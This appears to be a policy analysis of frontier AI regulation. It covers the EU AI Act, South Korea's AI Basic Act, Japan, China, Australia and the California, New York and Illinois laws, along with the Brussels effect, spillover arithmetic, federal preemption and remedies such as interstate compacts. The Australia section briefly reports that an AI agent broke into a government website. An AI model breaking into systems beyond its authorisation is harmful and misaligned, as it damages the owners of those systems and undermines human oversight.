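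Japan passed a law to promote AI in May 2025. It asks companies to cooperate with the government and lets officials investigate and give advice, but it has no penalties and no special duties for frontier developers. Japan has had an AI safety institute since February 2024. No Japanese developer competes with the leading American or Chinese ones.

China shows that a government can regulate AI heavily without regulating catastrophic risk. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have had to follow rules on content, and those whose services could influence public opinion have had to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. These controls apply before release and are in some ways stricter than anything in Europe, but they mainly govern what a chatbot says. They cover only services for the public in China, so a company can publish a model's weights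 for anyone abroad to download without the same check. Government-backed bodies have published voluntary frameworks that discuss loss of control and misuse for weapons, but at the start of 2026 China had no statute comparable to the American frontier laws, even though it hosts DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and several other leading developers and plainly has the officials to write one.

Separating the two kinds of capacity therefore does not make the capacity view fit the evidence. All six governments could draft a frontier law, but the UK and the US, which have the strongest reputations for testing models, do not have one. The EU passed its law first and then began hiring people to enforce it, so there, at least, the capacity came from the law.

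### South Korea and Australia

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Jie (2026), in *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*, reported that officials called its duties for frontier AI a world first. They were the first in any single country, but the EU's had already applied for more than five months. Jie also contrasts Korea's technical threshold with the EU law's focus on how people use AI, but the EU law also has a compute threshold, which is lower than Korea's.

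According to *프런티어 AI, 규제 틀 안으로…안전관리 의무화 확산* (김, 2026), the Korean duties apply to an AI system only if it took at least 10²⁶ operations to train, uses the most advanced AI technology, and poses a risk of broad and serious effects on life, physical safety or basic rights. The company must then identify, assess and reduce risks, set up a way to monitor and respond to accidents, and send the results to the science minister.

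In January the government believed that no model in the world met all three conditions. Companies have released much stronger models since, so some may now meet them, but nobody is likely to be fined soon. Shin & Kim's *AI Basic Act Update* (2026) explains that the ministry will wait at least a year before imposing fines and will investigate only in exceptional cases until then. The largest fine is 30 million won, about $20,300, and Jie notes that it applies only to a company that ignores an order to correct a problem.

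| | EU | South Korea | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | More than 10²⁵ operations, or designation by the Commission | At least 10²⁶ operations | More than 10²⁶ operations |
| Further conditions | None | Most advanced technology, and a risk of broad and serious harm | More than $500 million in revenue, for the main duties |
| Who decides whether safeguards are adequate | The Commission | The company reports to the science minister | The company, in its own framework |
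| Largest fine | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | About $20,300 | $1 million per violation |
| Fines possible since | August 2026 | Not before January 2027 | January 2026 |

Korea's law fits the capacity view only loosely. The country set up an AI safety institute in November 2024, a month before its legislature passed the act, but the Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* describes the preparations during 2025 as insufficient. Politics may explain more. The government presented the act mainly as a way to grow the domestic AI industry, and added safety duties that were easy for a legislature to pass because they were unlikely to apply to Korean companies for years. Kim Kyeong-man, a deputy minister, said, "It passed because we needed a foundation to keep the discussion going."

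That discussion has continued, and 안 (2026), in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*, counted nine bills to amend the act between 22 June and 3 August. One, from the conservative opposition, would let the state designate and manage models that pose a serious danger to national security or public safety. The Commission has a similar power to designate a model regardless of its training compute.

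Australia is the best evidence so far that harm can lead to a frontier AI law. In September 2026 OpenAI told the Australian government that an AI agent had broken into a government website. By mid-November the government had decided it had not received enough information about the incident, and had announced plans for compulsory independent evaluations, incident reports and a new regulator. Australia has no leading developer of its own, but the duties would apply to any frontier company that wants to do business there.

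The exposure view predicts this sequence, in which a law follows an injury. But Australia has not yet settled whom its law will cover or when it will start. The sequence also cannot explain the EU's or South Korea's law, because both passed in 2024, before any such incident.

### The Brussels effect

Most of the companies that the EU's duties cover are American or Chinese. Any protection from the Act therefore depends on whether those companies change what they do, and whether they do so everywhere or only in Europe. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, uses the term "Brussels effect" for the EU's power to set rules for the rest of the world. The effect is *de facto* when companies apply the EU's rules to all their products because that is cheaper than making two versions, and *de jure* when other governments copy the rules into their own law.

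Bradford gives five conditions for the first form, and frontier models meet them unevenly.

The EU is a large market of about 450 million mostly well-off people, and a developer that left would leave that market to its competitors. Most of the relevant providers have signed the code of practice, which suggests that they want to stay.

The AI Office has all the legal powers it needs, but its evaluation unit is small and it has not yet completed a difficult case against a frontier developer. A company that expects little scrutiny has less reason to change its behaviour, even if the possible fine is very large.

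The effect requires a government with stricter rules than others have. The EU meets this condition because its threshold is lower and its fines are much higher than those of the American states. However, the leading companies already published safety frameworks voluntarily, so they might have done some of what looks like compliance anyway.

The EU AI Act applies to any company that sells to European consumers, so moving abroad doesn't exempt a company that still sells to them. A bank, by contrast, can shift its money to a country with lighter rules. Frontier developers can still keep their laboratories and computers outside the EU, so the EU has much more control over the sale of a model than over its development.

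The condition that a product be costly to split by market matters most for frontier models, and it applies more to training than to release. Training a model costs so much that no company would train a second one for Europe, so when a developer tests a model for dangerous abilities or fixes a weakness in its security, users everywhere benefit. Release is much easier to split, because a company can block European users, launch later in Europe or switch off one feature there.

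Companies have delayed AI products in Europe, withheld them, or changed them for European users, mostly because of the EU's laws on privacy and competition. Google launched its Bard chatbot in the EU in July 2023, months after launching it in the US and the UK. In 2024 Apple delayed several AI features in Europe, citing the EU's rules for large digital platforms, and Meta withheld models that could process images. After Italy's privacy regulator blocked ChatGPT in 2023, OpenAI added an age check for Italian users and a form that Europeans could use to object to the use of their data. In each case the company treated Europe separately, which is the opposite of a Brussels effect.

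There is less evidence about the systemic-risk duties. The Commission would not say in September which versions of the leading models were available in the EU, according to Cornelißen. Without that information, or a developer's account of what it changed because of the Act, it is hard to tell whether a developer is responding to the Act or doing what it already did. The Act is most likely to have a global effect on work that a company does once, such as safety tests, security and written risk assessments. A decision about whether to release a model will probably affect only Europe.

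The *de jure* form is also weak so far. South Korea passed its act after the EU's, but its threshold of 10²⁶ operations matches the one in the American bills, and its other two conditions are its own. California, New York and Illinois wrote rules on revenue that the EU lacks. Illinois's SB 3444 came closest to direct adoption because it would have accepted compliance with EU requirements, but it failed.

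Like the EU, South Korea has a market that gives it some influence over foreign AI companies. It requires a foreign AI company to appoint a local representative if, for example, the company has more than a million Korean users a day. In *South Korea AI Basic Act*, the International Trade Administration, the US government's export agency, advises American companies to check that they comply before they launch there.

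### Countries with neither developers nor regulators

Most countries have no leading AI developer, no testing institute and no market important enough for a company to change a model to keep it. A million daily users is about 2 per cent of South Korea's population, but more than the entire population of dozens of countries.

AI can still harm people in those countries. The House of Commons committee warns that foreign models, especially cheap Chinese ones with downloadable weights, could become embedded throughout the British economy while their makers stay outside the UK's jurisdiction. The same could happen in Malawi or Paraguay, whose governments have no AI Security Institute to assess those models. A hospital or power company there may depend on a model that no local official could test.

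The EU's law gives these countries only indirect protection. If it makes a developer test a model more carefully, users in Malawi benefit too. But the Act defines systemic risk by its impact on the European market and requires providers to reduce risks "at Union level". If the Commission withdrew a dangerous model from Europe, people elsewhere could go on using it. If the model's weights had been published, downloaded copies would remain on their computers whatever any government ordered.

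They may also hear about accidents late or not at all, since even Australia's government and a leading EU legislator were unhappy with how they learned of OpenAI's incidents. A government with no legal right to a report and little commercial importance depends on a company or another government choosing to warn it.

International bodies could give such countries more of a say, but few take part in them. In 2024, a United Nations advisory body examined seven prominent international initiatives on AI governance and found that seven countries took part in all of them and 118 in none. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, describes a newer proposal by Finland and Norway for an international body to monitor AI safety. Twenty other countries have signed the proposal and the EU supports it, but the US government opposes international regulation. Without American cooperation, the body would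 have trouble monitoring most of the leading laboratories.

### What readiness indices measure

Several organisations rank countries by how well prepared they are for AI, and these rankings might serve as a Squire index for the world. The consultancy Oxford Insights scored 188 governments in its 2024 index, using 40 indicators of government, the technology sector, and data and infrastructure. The International Monetary Fund's index covers 174 economies and combines measures of digital infrastructure, workers' skills and labour policy, innovation, and regulation. In both indexes, rich countries generally score much higher than poor ones.

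These readiness scores are of little use for explaining frontier laws. They measure whether a country can adopt AI and profit from it, but hardly measure whether its officials could examine a dangerous model. Oxford Insights ranked the United States first, though the US has no federal frontier law. Both indices also include signs of good regulation or governance, so using them to predict AI laws would be partly circular.

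International counts of AI legislation have the same problem that makes American trackers hard to compare. Stanford University's AI Index found that mentions of AI in the legislative proceedings of 75 countries rose by 21.3 per cent in 2024, to 1,889. A mention may be a law, an amendment or a passing remark, so the total does not separate countries that regulate frontier models from those that pay for computers in schools.

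### Hosting developers and having a frontier law

| Government | Leading developers it hosts | Binding frontier law |
|---|---|---|
| US federal government | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, SpaceX | None |
| China | DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and others | None at the start of 2026 |
| United Kingdom | Google DeepMind, which an American company owns | None |
| European Union | None, though Mistral in Paris is a smaller competitor | Yes, with fines since August 2026 |
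| South Korea | None | Yes, with no fines before January 2027 |
| Japan | None | None |

None of the three governments that host leading developers has a frontier law, but two of the other three do. The exposure view predicts the opposite if exposure means having the companies that build the models. If exposure instead means a danger that every country shares, the view avoids this problem but predicts a law in all six places, and only two have one. The capacity view does no better, because all four governments without a law could have written one.

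The political view fits best. A government has more to lose from strict rules when it hosts the industry than when the companies it regulates are mostly foreign. The history of the EU's Act supports this. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy tried to replace binding rules for the most general models with codes of conduct. France had a promising developer in Mistral, and Germany had one in Aleph Alpha. The three countries lost to a majority of governments and legislators with less at stake.

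The support is weak, though, because there are only six cases. If two of the six governments had passed laws at random, there would be a 20 per cent chance that both were among the three without a leading developer. The chance rises to 40 per cent if Google DeepMind is counted as American, which moves the UK into that group. Adding Australia as a seventh government, assuming it passes its law, would lower the 20 per cent to 11, but Australia is a candidate for the table only because it announced a law. California is also a clear exception, since it hosts four of the seven large American developers and regulated them before any other state did.

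## What a mismatch means for who writes the rules on frontier AI

Most of the people a state's frontier law protects live in other states. If California's SB 53 prevented a catastrophe that would have struck Americans everywhere, about 88 per cent of the people it protected would live outside California. Economists call this a spillover, a cost or benefit of one place's action that falls on people elsewhere. Spillovers can lead a legislature to do less than the whole country would want, and sometimes more.

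### A state's share of the benefit

Suppose a rule is worth *B* to everyone it protects, a state has a share *s* of those people, and the rule costs the state *c* in lost taxes, jobs and administration. A legislature that counts only its own residents will pass the rule alone if

*sB* > *c*.

California has about 11.6 per cent of the US population and Illinois about 3.7 per cent. The other numbers in this illustration are invented. Suppose the rule is worth $10 billion a year to Americans and costs them $2.5 billion, so the country clearly gains. Suppose also that 60 per cent of the cost falls in California, because it hosts most of the big developers, and only 2 per cent in Illinois.

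| | California | Illinois |
|---|---|---|
| Local benefit, *sB* | $1.16 billion | $0.37 billion |
| Local cost, *c* | $1.5 billion | $0.05 billion |
| Passes the rule alone? | No | Yes |

Illinois gets less out of the rule than California does but passes it anyway, because almost all the cost lands elsewhere. If *k* is a state's share of the total cost *C*, the condition becomes

*B* / *C* > *k* / *s*.

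California would need a rule to be worth more than five times its total cost before passing it. Illinois would need the rule to be worth only a little over half its total cost, so it might pass one that cost the country more than it was worth. A state with no developers can regulate at little cost to itself, whether or not the rule is good.

The actual history only partly fits this arithmetic. California acted first, although it had the most to lose. But SB 53 mostly made enforceable what the large developers were already doing, so *c* was small, and Governor Newsom had vetoed the more demanding SB 1047. Illinois then added the audits. The arithmetic doesn't explain why states such as Pennsylvania, which had very little to lose by passing a frontier law, didn't pass one.

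One reason may be that a later law is worth only what it adds to existing ones. If developers already follow California's rules everywhere, Pennsylvanians get most of the benefit without a law of their own, and a copy of SB 53 would add little to their safety. Legislators also care about things the formula leaves out, such as people in other states and credit for going first.

Congress has a problem similar to California's. Americans are about 4 per cent of the world's population, but the United States hosts nearly all the leading Western AI developers.

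### Who should write the rules

OpenAI favours reverse federalism, its plan for a few large states to pass matching laws. Chris Lehane, its chief global affairs officer, told Politico that the company wanted big states to "mirror each other" (interview reposted by Encode, 2026). In July, Lehane (2026) wrote in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* that these laws should require a published safety framework with risk assessments, reports of serious incidents, and independent audits. He wants states to do little more than this. He thinks testing models and judging threats to national security need federal experts with access to classified systems.

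Others object to large states setting national policy. Thierer wrote in *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on “AI at a Crossroads”* that "Sacramento and Albany should not be dictating AI policy for the entire nation." On this view, the risks and the market are national, conflicting state rules would slow American companies in their race with China, and voters in Ohio have no say over what California's legislature does. Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute told Reason that any comprehensive AI regulation California passes will probably become the national standard. He agrees with OpenAI about the mechanism but considers it a danger.

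People who want one federal rule disagree about how strict it should be. President Trump's administration wants a light one. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, has proposed a federal law that would be stricter than any state's.

The third position is that states should keep acting until a better federal law is in force. Brad Carson, a former congressman who runs Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that state lawmakers have been the backstop on technology for two decades while Congress stalled. He also worries that a federal law would stop states from responding to unforeseen harms. Some Republicans also say Congress has failed to act. When Florida's House speaker said that AI regulation should be left to Washington, Governor Ron DeSantis replied that Washington wasn't acting, according to AM 920 The Answer's *Trump tried to block state AI regulations*.

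The arithmetic partly supports all three. Illinois can push costs onto people who cannot vote there, which is an argument for a federal rule. But a state that hosts the industry will tend to regulate too little, and a national government that hosts it may do the same, which is an argument for letting other states act.

### How far a state's law reaches

A state's power over a distant developer comes from the developer's customers in that state. American courts generally let a state enforce its laws against a company that deliberately does business there, if the case concerns the company's business in the state.

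The Supreme Court reads the Constitution's clause on interstate commerce as forbidding states to discriminate against businesses from other states, even where Congress has passed no law. The leading recent case, *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), concerned California's ban on selling pork from pigs whose mothers were kept in very small pens. Nearly all the farms were in other states, and the producers argued that California was in effect regulating farming across the country.

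The producers lost. All nine justices rejected the idea that a law is almost automatically invalid because it changes what businesses do outside the state. But six accepted that courts may weigh a neutral law's burden on interstate commerce against its local benefits, and strike the law down if the burden is clearly excessive.

The frontier laws look fairly safe after *Ross*. They apply the same duties to every developer above the thresholds, and California's law falls most heavily on Californian companies. Illinois has no large developer of its own to protect, so it would be hard to accuse the state of favouring one.

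The balancing test is harder for Illinois to meet because it counts *local* benefits. Most of a frontier law's benefit goes to people elsewhere, so a challenger could argue that Illinois is burdening a national industry to benefit 3.7 per cent of the country. The law is probably most vulnerable on internal use. California's pork law covered only meat sold in California, but a framework required by Illinois has to deal with the risks of models that a company uses inside its own laboratory, perhaps in another state, and may never sell in Illinois. Companies could also challenge the duty to publish as compelled speech, as retailers did with New York's pricing rule.

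Even a valid state law protects people outside the state only if developers apply it everywhere. As with the EU's rules, developers are most likely to do that for work they do once, such as writing a safety framework or undergoing an audit. Incident reports are different because they go to officials in the states that require them. Whistleblower protection, which New York's law leaves out, is also different.

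Developers have so far done little to carry out their threat to leave. Trahan (2026), in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*, points out that California is still home to many of the world's top AI companies after most of a year under SB 53. That is weak evidence about leverage, because complying with SB 53 costs little. California, New York and Illinois together have about 21 per cent of the country's people, and no developer would give up that market to avoid an audit. It is less clear whether a developer would give it up to avoid a rule that delayed its best model by three months, because no state has tried such a rule.

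Reverse federalism therefore works best for duties that developers can easily accept. OpenAI's list contains the duties the three states have already enacted, and Lehane warns against "policy creep" beyond them. A state that wanted the power to halt a release would have to depart from the common standard.

### Whether the states can enforce their laws

The three states gave the work to quite different agencies, none of which was created to oversee AI models. California's reports go to its Office of Emergency Services, which spends most of its time on wildfires, earthquakes and floods, while the Attorney General brings any court case. New York's new office is part of a department that supervises banks and insurers and already examines their cybersecurity. Illinois's emergency agency also oversees nuclear safety, so it has at least some experience with technical inspections.

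Enforcing the states' laws takes less technical skill than one might expect. An official who checks whether a company followed its own framework needs to think like a lawyer or an auditor. California's law doesn't let officials reject a framework as too weak, so they don't need to know how to design a better one. The hard part is finding out what happened inside the company. For that, the states depend on the company's own reports, employees who come forward and, in Illinois from 2028, auditors.

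The Center for American Entrepreneurship's *America needs a consistent national approach to AI regulation* (2026) objects that nobody yet has the infrastructure for credible audits. California has begun to build some. According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), Newsom signed two bills in September. One sets criteria for designating independent organisations that verify AI systems. The other creates a register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029 and bars unregistered auditors from doing the audits the law covers. OpenAI supported both bills, while the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, said they would add to the patchwork of AI rules. Illinois's audits begin a year before California's register has to exist, so the first auditors may have to work without it.

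Money need not be the main obstacle. The US Commerce Department's centre for testing AI models gets $10 million a year, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). New York can charge large developers for the cost of its office. If the office had the same budget and seven companies split the cost equally, each would pay about $1.4 million a year, less than 0.3 per cent of the revenue threshold for a "large" developer.

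Expertise is harder for a state to acquire. It would compete for researchers with the companies it regulates, and much of what governments know about nuclear and biological weapons is classified, so officials in Albany may not be allowed to learn why a model's answer is dangerous. Lehane is right that no state can fully match a well-run federal evaluator.

The actual federal evaluator, however, is in poor shape. The Commerce Department's centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), has about an eighth of the budget of its British counterpart. A new director lasted days in April 2026, the next resigned after a few months, and the centre has no permanent leader. It has stopped publishing its findings. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior officials would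 move there. Critics told ABC News that politics could influence the centre's findings, though others thought being closer to the president might bring it more money.

CAISSI has no law of its own either. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) describes a bill that would give it one, which a House committee approved in June. The federal government has the people best able to test models, but it gets access mainly by agreement with developers. States can require developers to report but cannot test the models themselves. Moving all authority to the federal government today would replace the states' legal powers with an evaluator that has $10 million.

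### The fight over preemption

Congress has come close to preempting state AI laws, which means overriding them with federal law, and the White House has tried to discourage them without Congress.

| When | Measure | What it would do to state laws | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2025 | Provision in the budget bill | Ban states from regulating AI for ten years | Removed by the Senate, 99 to 1 |
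| December 2025 | Executive order | Threaten them with lawsuits and loss of grants | In force |
| June 2026 | Draft Great American AI Act | Preempt laws on developing AI models for three years | Partly replaced by the FRONTIER Act |
| July 2026 | FRONTIER Act | Bar new state duties on frontier transparency, audits and incident reports | Sent to committee; a sponsor is revising it |

The House passed the ten-year ban, but the Senate voted on 1 July 2025 to remove it, which Hung (2026) calls a clear rejection. According to Trahan, the White House then failed to get the same ban into a defence bill.

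In December 2025, President Trump issued an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states, particularly over laws that unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce, according to The Regulatory Review's *President Trump Targets State AI Regulations* (2026). The Commerce Department had 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" state laws. Agencies were also to consider making grants conditional on a state either having no AI law or promising not to enforce the one it has, according to Jenner & Block's *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order in Attempt to Preempt State AI Laws*.

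An order like this cannot cancel a state law. OpenAI itself had written earlier that preemption would take an act of Congress, as National Law Review noted. Its threat to grants is also weaker than it sounds. Cody Venzke of the ACLU told Roll Call that the government has limited power to change grant conditions by itself when Congress created the programme (*State politics color reception to Trump’s AI framework order*, 2026).

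The administration was slow to carry out its threats. The Commerce Department missed its deadline, according to MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* (2026). In June, an Associated Press story in Fortune (2026) found no indication that the White House had sued over a state's AI law or withheld money. However, Shaping Tomorrow's *Preemption by Other Means* (2026) had reported in May that the Justice Department had intervened against Colorado's AI Act. Both reports could be true if the department joined a case that someone else had started.

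Congress tried again in June, when Trahan and Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, published a 269-page draft, the Great American AI Act. Its duties on large developers resembled California's, with fines of up to $1 million a day. Trahan's office wrote in a document that the three states' frontier laws would be "federalized", but Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) noted that the bill did not distinguish federalizing those laws from preempting them. Carson said the bill would turn the floor set by state laws into a federal ceiling. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reported that industry and labour groups also opposed it.

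Obernolte and Trahan put the frontier provisions into a separate bill in July, the FRONTIER Act. According to Rep. Lori Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), it would go further than any state law in several ways:

- Federal officials would set minimum requirements for safety frameworks.
- The biggest developers would have to hire a federally licensed organisation to judge whether their precautions are good enough.
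- The Commerce Secretary could suspend a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, at first for up to 45 days.
- State attorneys general could opt in to receive reports and help enforce the act.

In return, states could not impose *new* duties on audits, incident reporting or transparency about catastrophic risk. The summary doesn't make clear whether existing laws would survive. The word "new" suggests they would, but the summary also describes the clause as aimed at the California, New York and Illinois statutes.

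In a November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed federal legislation that would include mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the laboratories and government power to block risky training. No state has such a law or the staff to run one.

The midterm elections changed the prospects for all these bills. *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (Franzen, 2026) reported the next day that Democrats had won both chambers. Trahan is now strengthening the FRONTIER Act to give independent evaluators access inside the largest laboratories, require developers to report near misses, and let the government order specific corrections.

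Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, expects a stronger bill with narrower preemption to pass early in 2027. His provisional count gave Democrats up to 261 House seats and 56 Senate seats, four short of the 60 votes that most Senate bills need. Revell (2026), in *How Democrats’ midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI*, points out that President Trump also keeps his veto. Overriding it would take at least eleven Republican senators and 29 Republican representatives. Hashim thinks Trump might sign such a bill after his party's defeat, but that is a guess, and states would be unwise to plan around it.

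### Whether federal pressure slowed the states

Fewer states passed AI laws in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier, but some of the states that passed none had no legislative session, so the national totals are mixed evidence.

If states feared losing federal broadband money, those with the most at stake should have been the least likely to pass AI laws. Brennen compared the states' funding from the $42.5 billion Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment programme on 1 July 2026. States that had passed an AI law that year averaged $742 million and the rest averaged $921 million, as one would expect if the threat was deterring states.

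The difference shrinks after two adjustments to the groups. California, with $1.86 billion, was still in session in July and has passed AI laws since. Moving it to the first group changes that group's average to $780 million and the second group's to $874 million. (Brennen's article swaps these two figures, but they are consistent with the earlier averages only as given here.) Four states in the second group held no regular session in 2026, including Texas, which has the largest allocation of any state at $3.3 billion. Without those four, the second average is about $812 million. A gap of about $30 million between groups this varied means very little. The order also applies only to money for purposes other than building networks, so a state's total funding overstates what it could lose.

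Individual bills give better evidence of an effect. In Utah, Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative, proposed a frontier bill modelled on those of California and New York. Lawfare reports that it won unanimous support in committee. The White House then sent legislators a one-sentence memo saying it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which died in the state Senate. In Louisiana, a sponsor named Cox gave up several AI bills to protect rural broadband funding that the White House had threatened. "I'm not going to do anything to hurt that," Cox said in Broadband Breakfast's *Louisiana AI Bills Halted After Trump White House Threatens BEAD Funding*. MultiState reports that the threat also made Virginia's legislators hold back.

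The White House lobbied against safety and transparency duties for AI developers in at least six Republican-controlled states (Florida, Utah, Nebraska, Missouri, Tennessee and Louisiana), according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised by PYMNTS. Tennessee and Nebraska still passed AI laws in 2026, covering chatbots and algorithmic pricing. Brennen suggests that the order may have pushed legislators towards child safety and data centres, which the order said states should remain free to regulate.

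Federal pressure therefore seems to have changed the subject of state laws more than their number, and mostly in Republican states. Illinois, a Democratic state, passed its frontier law in the same months. The pressure has made the mismatch worse by leaving a few Democratic states to write frontier rules. It also makes the effect of party control harder to judge, because a Republican legislature may have dropped a well-liked frontier bill because of the president. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that sponsoring such a bill did not stop Fiefia from going on to unseat a sitting state senator.

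### Remedies

A model law would be the easiest remedy. Experts could draft a common text, correct mistakes such as New York's failure to define "large frontier model", and update it as the technology changes. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* already describes a consensus forming around published safety frameworks, including in the Michigan and Massachusetts bills. But most states have not copied California's text, so a better draft would mainly help those that already want a law.

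States could also share staff. California, New York and Illinois will soon receive similar reports from the same few companies, and three separate teams would waste scarce experts. A joint technical unit could read all the reports, notice when a company tells two states different things, and advise each attorney general. State insurance regulators already pool much of their technical work through a national association. A joint unit would make existing laws work better without extending them to anyone new. The states would need legal permission to exchange confidential reports, and the unit would still lack classified information.

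An interstate compact, a binding agreement between states, goes further because it combines the members' shares of the benefit. In the invented example, California would lose $340 million by passing the rule alone. If New York, with 5.8 per cent of the population, bears 5 per cent of the cost, the three states together would gain about $2.11 billion and pay about $1.68 billion, so the rule would be worthwhile for the group. California would still lose unless the other two compensated it, which they could afford to do.

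Real compacts are slow because every member has to enact the same text, and changing it usually means going back to every legislature. Congress must also consent if a compact would increase the states' power at the federal government's expense, and a compact on frontier AI might well do so. This slowness is a serious weakness when the leading models change every few months.

Only federal law can make a rule apply in all fifty states. Congress can set a floor, which states may exceed, or a ceiling, which they may not. A floor addresses states that regulate too little because the benefits go elsewhere, while a ceiling addresses states that can shift costs onto others, like Illinois in the example. Which is better depends on how strong the federal rule is and whether anyone enforces it. A ceiling set at the level of SB 53 and enforced by an evaluator in CAISSI's condition would protect people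 less than the present arrangement, because states could not add to it. There is a better case for letting Trahan's revised bill replace state laws, if Congress also pays for the staff.

Car pollution law is one model for a compromise. The Clean Air Act lets California ask for federal permission to set stricter standards than the national ones. Other states may copy California's standards but may not write their own. Carmakers therefore face at most two sets of standards, and California can still act before the federal government does. A similar clause for frontier AI would address most of OpenAI's complaint about a patchwork and some of Carson's about a ceiling. But it would have blocked Illinois's audits unless California had adopted them first. It would also depend on federal permission, and in 2025 Congress and President Trump cancelled several of California's permissions.

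None of the federal options will be available soon, but a joint technical unit could start with an agreement between three governors and whatever permission their lawyers say is needed to share reports. New York's and Illinois's laws take effect on 1 January 2027, days before the new Congress meets.
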